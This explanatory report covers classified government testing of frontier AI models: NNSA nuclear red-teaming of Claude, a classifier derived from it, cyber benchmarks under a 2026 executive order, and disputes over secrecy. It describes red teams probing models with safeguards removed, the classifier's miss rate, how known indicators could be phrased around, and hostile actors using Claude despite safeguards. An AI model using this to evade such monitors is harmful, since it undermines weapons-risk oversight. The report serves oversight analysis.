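# Classified and secure government facilities for testing frontier AI models

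## Why some AI tests need a classified site

Governments test the most capable AI models, called frontier models, for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping someone build a nuclear or biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Much of this testing needs only an internet connection and an account with the company that built the model. Some takes place in a classified site, which is a building, network or commercial cloud region that a government has approved to hold secret information. Most of the public record on these sites is American, but Britain is a useful comparison.

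In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model to get answers, which is called inference. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. A red team can usually work remotely by sending questions to the company's servers. But if the questions contain classified information, sending them to an unapproved server would disclose it, so somebody has to bring the weights to a classified site.

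The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure would do. To see it, a person needs a clearance for that level and a need to know the particular information. Restricted Data is a separate category, governed by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that covers nuclear weapons and the material for them. Most information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Under the Act, as Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains, certain nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created, whoever creates it, and this rule may well apply to the output of an AI model. In practice, the rule has been less automatic. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) left it to the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide, personally and in writing, that privately generated information was Restricted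 Data.

A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building approved to hold the most tightly guarded intelligence. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. American nuclear weapons systems are air-gapped, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A system or building needs formal approval, called accreditation, before it may hold classified information, so a company cannot start classified work just by locking a server room.

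Five bodies do most of the testing or organize it:

- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, leads American tests of what AI models could contribute to nuclear and radiological threats.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, helps to measure how well models can hack and runs an AI Security Center.
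- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits inside the Commerce Department's standards agency and oversees voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, some of which, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported, provide for tests in classified environments.
- The TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, brings experts from several US agencies into national security tests of AI.
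- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government.

### Secret answers, secret threats and dangerous models

There are three quite different reasons for moving a test into a secure site, and they call for different protections.

Some AI tests need a classified site because the right answers are secret. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon. It asks the model a hard technical question and gets a confident, detailed reply. Nobody at the company can tell whether the reply is right. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory could, but confirming it would disclose the secret, because the company's engineers would then know which of many plausible answers is correct. Telling them the reply is wrong would also help them, since it rules out a possibility.

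The 2014 US Code of Federal Regulations forbade holders of Restricted Data to "confirm or expand upon" the technical accuracy of classified information already in public, and the current Code keeps a "no comment" policy. A Department of Energy briefing defines comment broadly, as any activity that would let an unauthorized person locate classified information or confirm that it is accurate. Grading an AI model's answers one by one and giving the grades to people without clearances fits that definition fairly well. The grading therefore has to happen where only cleared people can see it, and the company gets a less detailed summary.

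A company that tests without such a site gets incomplete results. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 safety report on the o1 model that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement. Experts met the same difficulty at workshops that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, held in 2025 on the security of civilian nuclear material, though the Forum did not consider it insurmountable.

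In biology and hacking, more of the answers are in journals and public code, but a government may still want to hide the questions. A test of whether a model can help with one particular route to one particular pathogen shows any reader which route the intelligence agencies worry about, and perhaps that they have a source inside a program pursuing it. A hacking test built on an unpublished software flaw reveals the flaw. Test questions are also kept private so that developers cannot train on them, but ordinary access controls are enough for that. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) quotes a June 2026 executive order that told three agency heads to maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability.

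The model itself can also need guarding. If it is good enough at hacking or weapons science, anyone who steals the weights also gets that ability, and a test that gives the model tools and a network may let it act on systems outside the test. In an exercise with US intelligence agencies, Anthropic's Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems, according to an American official cited in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. A foreign intelligence service would want both the model and the list of weaknesses it found.

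Tests that use classified answers or threat information require cleared staff and accredited rooms, even if anyone can rent the model being tested for a few dollars. A dangerous model requires very strong protection for its weights, which the research organization RAND calls Security Level 5, but nothing else in the building has to be classified. In principle, a company could build that protection on its own premises. The two kinds of protection guard against different people, and a building can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. Classification keeps the government's secrets from the company's engineers, among others, while weight security keeps the company's secrets from everyone, including the staff of the government site.

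### Testing a model and putting it to work

Most news about AI on classified networks concerns officials using models for their daily work rather than testing them. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Those agreements give soldiers and analysts access to models but do not commit anyone to test how the models could help a terrorist. Users want a model that is reliable and available, while testers often want one with its safeguards weakened or retrained for the forbidden task, since that is closer to what a determined thief would have.

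Red teams and intelligence analysts run models on the same kind of chip, and often on the same machines. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the NNSA office that assesses AI models uses classified computing facilities that also serve its work on foreign weapons, reactors and crisis support. The number of chips in classified facilities is therefore an upper limit on how many are available for testing. The distinction between testing a model and using it was even less clear in the Mythos exercise, in which the model tested the government's own systems.

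### The October 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which ordered federal agencies to build up this kind of testing by set deadlines. Participation stayed voluntary for companies. The Commerce Department, through its AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI), would be the companies' main point of contact and would lead unclassified pre-release tests of models' hacking, biological, chemical and autonomous abilities. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk, and other agencies would add classified tests in their own fields. The agency planning to use a model for national security work, rather than the institute, would decide whether it was suitable.

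The orders in section 3.3 of the memorandum ran on clocks that started at the signature:

| Deadline | Agency | Order |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Develop rapid, systematic classified testing of models' ability to detect, generate or worsen hacking threats |
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to develop rapid, systematic testing for nuclear and radiological risks |
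| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Department of Energy | Complete initial nuclear evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA's getting access to it |
| May 22, 2025 (210 days) | Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for classified tests of chemical and biological risks |
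| July 21, 2025 (270 days), then yearly | Department of Energy; AI Safety Institute | Report findings to the President |
| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | Department of Energy | Set up a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests |

The nuclear order, section 3.3(f)(iii), gives the most detail on what a test site has to contain. It called for infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". It also asked for regularly updated automated evaluations and an interface for human red teams. To move models into these facilities quickly and securely, it asked for "technical and legal tooling" that would cover the government's own models, models with public weights, and companies' proprietary models. The legal tooling matters because a company that hands over its most valuable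 file wants to know in advance who may copy it and who pays if it leaks.

The evaluations had to test the model roughly as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on chosen material) or other changes that might reveal more of its ability. The yearly report to the President had to include recommendations on whether anything needed correcting, including steps to stop the unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data, and an assessment of whether the testing methods were adequate.

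The requirements are less strict than the deadlines suggest. The NSA "shall develop" its capability, but the Department of Energy "shall seek to develop" its own. The 30-day limit on a nuclear evaluation begins only when the model is available to the NNSA "at an appropriate classification level". Negotiation, transfer and installation happen before then, and may well take up most of the time the government needs to examine a new model.

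Chemical and biological testing began at an earlier stage, with a roadmap for future classified tests. The roadmap had to settle the tests' scope, scale and priority, and how to protect secret information used in them. The memorandum also asked for safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development", because a government laboratory that checks whether AI can help make a biological weapon can look to outsiders as if it is making one. The Department of Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret the results.

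All agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer.

### What became of the orders

The memorandum is no longer in force. On June 5, 2026, a little over nineteen months after it was issued, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" it and its associated guidance. Every deadline in the table fell after the change of administration in January 2025, so the officials who had to meet them worked for a different President from the one who set them.

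The nuclear work did go ahead. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (June 2025) requested money to "maintain" a repeatable framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability, which implies that the framework already existed. The request also describes evaluating the nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of frontier models at appropriate classification levels, almost the same wording as the memorandum. The 2027 request repeats the phrase but changes the verb for the framework from "maintain" to "advance".

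This is decent evidence that a capability existed by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that the memorandum created it, because the NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude since April 2024, six months before the memorandum was signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A budget document also does not show that the NNSA ever finished an evaluation within 30 days. For the whole nuclear threat science program, which includes AI, the department requested $190.5 million for 2026, but Congress held funding at $148 million, the same as the year before. The request for 2027 is $200.1 million. These figures do not show whether the NSA met its own deadline or whether anyone wrote the biological roadmap.

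The replacement memorandum is mostly about using AI. It orders faster purchasing of the newest models, a plan for high-security computing facilities, and an "AI test range for national security use cases" if Congress provides the money. It also asks the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security, and offers willing companies joint red-team exercises and help with security. Its public text does not contain the words "nuclear" or "biological", or any equivalent of the earlier order for the NNSA to build a testing capability. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could contain such an order. The June 2026 executive order, signed three days before the rescission, supports hacking tests. The NNSA's nuclear tests have a budget line, and the request for 2027 went to Congress before the rescission.

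## The nuclear weapons tests of Claude

The NNSA's tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, are the best-documented classified tests of an AI model's nuclear knowledge, though most of the public information is about the arrangements rather than the results. Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the agency to February 2024 in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (a system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model). Testing of Claude 3 Sonnet started in April 2024 in a Top Secret Amazon cloud that the Energy Department already used, WIRED reported in 2025. Anthropic told Axios it believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

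The tests began with Claude 3 Sonnet when both it and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, were already on sale. The pilot program, due to run until February 2025, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Passing the early tests was therefore not a condition of release, and if the testers had found something alarming, the public would already have had access to it for weeks or months.

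The NNSA's red team tried to get Claude to help someone misuse nuclear technology, especially to develop a weapon. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios of a need to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose "nuclear or radiological risks". Radiological risks include dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Dirty bombs are far less destructive than nuclear weapons but far easier to build, so a model that can't help someone build a nuclear weapon might still help them build a dirty bomb. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the questions or explained how the testers graded the answers.

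The findings are also secret. In November 2024 Anthropic said only that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The 2025 system card has one paragraph on nuclear risk, which Anthropic repeated almost word for word in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company runs no nuclear evaluations itself and does not publish the NNSA's. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance".

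Much less is public about the nuclear tests than about the biology tests in the 2025 card. In one biology test, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, though every participant still made critical errors. Readers have enough detail to question these results, for example because the groups were small or because the consulting firm Deloitte may have graded the plans too kindly. The public record of the nuclear tests has no scores, no comparison between successive Claude models, and no full list of the models that the NNSA tested.

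Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it, too, had a limited understanding of the people who might misuse a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the abilities that matter to them, and how those abilities translate into real risk, partly because of "information access restrictions".

### From secret findings to a filter

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to work on something that could leave the classified site. The result was a classifier, an AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels them as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter labels email. In its August 2025 account of the project, Anthropic describes the work roughly like this:

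1. The NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, meaning signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless.
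4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

The set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic made them up because it did not want to share its users' conversations with a nuclear weapons agency, and the NNSA could not share its secrets. Anthropic described these limits on sharing information as harder to overcome than any of the technical problems.

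The list of indicators makes the method usable despite the secrecy, because an engineer can learn what a suspicious conversation looks like without learning the right answers to the questions in it. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish useful answers from useless ones, so it can flag a conversation in which Claude gave a useless answer. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) slightly overstates the classifier's ability by describing it as a tool for determining whether AI is providing knowledge of nuclear weapons that people could use for nefarious purposes. The classifier's existence also doesn't show that Claude ever gave the NNSA's testers a useful answer. Weapons experts who had never used Claude could presumably have written at least some of the list, and outsiders can't tell how much a year of testing in a Top Secret cloud added to it.

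### How well the filter works

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, mislabeled the other 5.2% as benign, and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the missed prompts as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, and later corrected the error.

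Anthropic did not give the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but it follows from the three percentages. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. That share is therefore about 73%. If the scored test had 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

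Eighty-one harmless prompts are a small sample. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 81 of them about 44% of the time. At 95% confidence, a test of 81 prompts with no false alarms rules out only false-alarm rates above roughly 3.6%, and only if the invented prompts resemble what real users write.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters because nearly everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics is harmless. Suppose that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. (These numbers are made up; Anthropic has published no real ones.) The filter would catch about 95 of the 100. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. The flags would still be useful if somebody reviewed them, but they would be a poor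 basis for banning users automatically.

The test score is also best treated as an upper estimate, because a filter generally does better on examples like those its makers tuned it on. Anthropic and the NNSA refined the classifier over several rounds on synthetic prompts, and Axios reported that Anthropic used such prompts both to train and to test it. Anthropic has not said whether it kept the prompts in the final test separate from the earlier ones.

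The classifier raised some false alarms on real conversations. By August 2025, Anthropic was running it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the tool correctly identified these conversations as discussions of current events.

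The classifier also caught some harmful prompts in real use, but the only example Anthropic gives involves its own staff. Some of its red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent deliberately alarming prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair but informal blind test. Anthropic published no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. The detection rate would be very hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

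### Do the tests address a real risk?

WIRED's 2025 report covered both sides of a dispute over whether this work is worth doing. Critics point out that the basic science of nuclear weapons is about eighty years old and largely public. Most would-be bomb makers are stopped instead by the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide, and a chatbot cannot supply either material. The modeling study *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) supports much of this argument. In its model, AI quickly shortens design work, while physics and the supply of material impose "hard stops". AI would then help most with design, which was already less difficult than getting the material.

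This argument is strong against the scenario of a lone amateur building a bomb with Claude's help, but weaker against a program that already has material, or a route to it, and is short of experienced designers. The open literature also doesn't amount to a working design. It contains mistakes and gaps, and the "no comment" policy exists because confirming a claim would help a bomb maker. A chatbot that is often wrong gives little help of this kind, because a bomb maker who cannot check its answers, like Anthropic's engineers, does not know which ones are right. This protection weakens as models become more reliable.

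It also depends on models knowing only what is in the literature. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* includes a "Limited AI" scenario in which models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, but it notes that the case for such a ceiling is getting weaker, since models have begun to produce new proofs and reaction mechanisms. Once models have original scientific insights, gaps in their training data may matter much less. By late 2026, they clearly have such insights in mathematics. Only people with the secret answers can find out whether the same is true of weapons physics, and this seems to be the best reason for the NNSA to keep testing even if every result so far has been dull.

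The same study would put some of the effort into detecting secret nuclear programs. In its model, the risk rises steeply if the world delays ambitious improvements in detection beyond about the third year. That figure depends on assumed parameters and on treating decisions to build a bomb as random events that happen at a given rate, which the study acknowledges they are not. The case for better detection doesn't depend on the figure, however. If nuclear material is the main obstacle, using inspectors and sensors to monitor it protects against every bomb program, including those that don't use chatbots.

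AI might shorten a nuclear weapons program or reduce the number of specialists it needs, even though, as critics also point out, all nine nuclear-armed states built their bombs without chatbots. Anthropic's 2025 system card reserved its more serious weapons threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs", for example by speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers. A superpower with its own weapons laboratories would gain little from Claude, but a middling state that is short of physicists might gain more.

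There is now some evidence that weapons programs use chatbots. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) covers a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described hostile actors turning to Claude for missile development despite its safeguards. The report's evidence concerns missiles rather than warheads, and these actors may not have received much help. Still, it is considerably harder than it was in 2025 to argue that serious weapons developers would not bother with a commercial chatbot.

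The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check a secret result. Suppose the NNSA reported that Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to help with a weapon. The safeguards might have worked, the model might never have seen the relevant material in training, or the testers might have asked the wrong questions. Each explanation would call for a different response, and the public cannot tell which is correct. The usual reply is that secrecy is unavoidable, because detailed grades would reveal weapons information, and that the NNSA is independent of Anthropic and has the needed expertise. Both points are fair, although the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, is also an Anthropic customer. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's weapons laboratories, which has nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem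 now* (2026).

The NNSA could probably publish more about its tests without revealing secrets: the names of the models, the dates, how long the testers had, and whether the safeguards were on. Publishing a verdict on each model is trickier. A finding that a model cannot help is harmless in itself, but if the agency published only those findings, people seeking nuclear weapons could infer from its silence which models might help them.

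### Whether the tests continued in 2026

The tests survived a change of administration that might have ended them. The Biden administration had called for classified AI tests in an October 2024 memorandum, but just after the presidential election that November, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would continue under the next administration. Nine months later, the NNSA and Anthropic announced the classifier. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 still described the partnership in the present tense. This is decent evidence that the arrangement was still in place, but weaker evidence that the NNSA had tested Opus 4.6, because most of the wording had already appeared in the previous year's card.

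Later that month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 4 (*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, Arms Control Today, 2026). Agencies had six months, until the end of August, to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not say that the tests were exempt or that they had stopped.

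On its face the order covers the nuclear tests, since the NNSA cannot red team Claude without running it. But the order did not end all of the government's testing. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that the intelligence agencies' exercise with Mythos went ahead while relations between the company and the administration were getting worse. That exercise concerned hacking, and the agencies had an obvious use for a model that could find vulnerabilities in their own networks. Testing Claude on nuclear weapons has no such immediate benefit for the people who run the tests, so the Mythos exercise is weak evidence about whether those tests continued.

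Anthropic's own publications changed at about the same time. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview summarizes findings on autonomy and on chemical and biological weapons, but has no heading for nuclear weapons. The card was the first written under a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, adopted in February, so the omission could be due to the new format rather than to the NNSA stopping its tests over the dispute. In a statement about working with the Energy Department on its Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, Anthropic lists the classifier among "past projects" and says it hopes to expand the relationship. This is also little evidence of whether the tests continued, since a finished classifier is a past project either way.

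Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed a nuclear test of any Claude model since February 2026, or to have announced an end to the tests. The NNSA's budget request for 2027 still includes money for assessing frontier models, so the agency is probably testing some developer's models. If it is no longer testing Claude, there may be nobody checking Anthropic's newest models for nuclear risks, because Anthropic has said that it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own.

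### Other developers

Anthropic intended other developers to adopt the classifier. In August 2025 it said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, which it had founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other developer seems to have announced doing so. Some may have built something similar without announcing it, since companies have reasons not to disclose exactly what their filters detect.

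Another company could probably adopt the software easily, but it would be harder to get the indicators and have somebody with clearances check the labels. In Anthropic's description of the plan, other developers build their safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". The agency would have to either repeat part of the work with each company or give them all the same list of indicators. A shared list would take less work and would probably catch most worrying questions about weapons, since these are much the same whichever chatbot receives them. But more people would see the list, and anyone who knows the indicators can try to phrase questions to avoid them.

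The filter doesn't protect models with public weights, however many companies adopt it. It works for Claude because Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls and can read the traffic, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter. The developer can act on a bad result only before it publishes the weights, so the NNSA would have to red-team these models before release, which is earlier than it did for Claude 3 Sonnet.

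## The government's cyber tests and the secrecy of their results

The NNSA has never published a result from its nuclear tests of AI models. The government's tests of hacking ability were less secret at first. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, published some of its findings on AI models until about June 2026, when President Trump gave the NSA the main role in deciding which models hack well enough to need special handling.

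### CAISI's agreements with developers

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so five developers had now volunteered for testing.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public still could not use. NIST did not list the evaluations, so they could have covered 40 different models or a handful tested many times.

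Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The agreements provide for tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. NIST did not say whether any of the 40 evaluations took place in a classified environment.

The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Meta was the most obvious absence. In late June the White House was still urging it to sign, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

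### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up a review of new models. It gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

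Testers score every model on a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Both the tasks and the threshold are secret. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Senator Budd (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate.

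The director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others. The order is not entirely clear about which determination this is. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order does not specify who measures each model against it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets the order to mean that the director also decides on each model. That interpretation is probably right, because the order gives no other official that job.

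Developers can then join a voluntary framework, which lets them ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early so they can fix their own systems. Developers can also help choose the partners.

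The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order. An earlier draft had 90 days, but Trump called off its signing in May, hours before the ceremony, because he didn't want to slow American companies down. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, called the shorter period a "game changer", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The cut is severe for testers because any days they spend installing a model on a classified system presumably count toward the 30, and classified facilities are short of chips.

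In return, the order promises developers "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with authorized access leaks the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limits on use may matter most to a company that doesn't want an intelligence agency to keep using its model after the test. But the order doesn't spell out any of these protections, and a standard closing clause says it creates no right enforceable in court. A developer that wants a remedy for a leak would need a separate contract. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target, and that companies may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

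Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is a limited concession because, as Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

The section covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen or was good at weapons physics would not be a covered frontier model if it was mediocre at breaking into computers. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, but they have no classified threshold or fixed review period.

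### How voluntary is it?

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

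The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these episodes to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration complied with its own order, because the bar on licensing applies only to section 3 and the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. This offers little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model, because the same government can use other powers to take it off the market. OpenAI's limited launch suggests that developers understand this risk.

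### Open-weight models

The order makes no exception for open-weight models, whose weights are public, but one emerged in August in press accounts of the framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open models. Defense One reported that the White House had told major developers the same thing.

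Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives a narrower version, in which the framework doesn't restrict open models after their release. Under that version, the government could still ask to see an American open model before its release. Outsiders can't tell which version is right because the framework is secret, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that the program concentrates on closed models.

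The government can test an open model after release without anyone's permission. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, on May 1. But the exclusion means the government gets no warning before release. That warning matters more for open models than for closed ones because developers cannot recall an open model once it is out. For now the damage is limited because, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, open models do not yet match the best American closed ones. But an open model could become dangerous at hacking while still behind the leading closed models, which may have reached that level months earlier.

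### What the public has been told

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The instruction is not public. But by November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

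Budd objected in a letter to the White House in late June. He pointed out that CAISI had published research on serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked only that CAISI keep working alongside it and publish where possible.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework and would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. At that point the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it.

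Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments on September 1. Two weeks later the science office released 132 pages with nearly all of the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussion.

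The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four things: the text of the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for AI security. In a letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the letter:

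| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

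The index of secret records lists messages to the labs starting on June 25, one day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The messages continued until at least mid-September, so the arrangement with OpenAI looks more like the start of a routine than a single favor. Defense One could not establish in August that the program was fully running, but the index is reasonable evidence that at least the part concerning partners was.

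According to the index, the government drew its trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received. That suggests developers put forward their own customers and officials approve them. If so, a hospital or small utility that buys little from the AI labs may never be considered, however badly it needs early access.

The national security exemption is harder to understand because it covers properly classified records, and the framework was reportedly not classified in August. The government may have classified it later, or the final text may contain secret passages that the August description did not mention. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is a strong claim about a seven-page description of a voluntary program that three companies had reviewed in draft. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these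 grounds.

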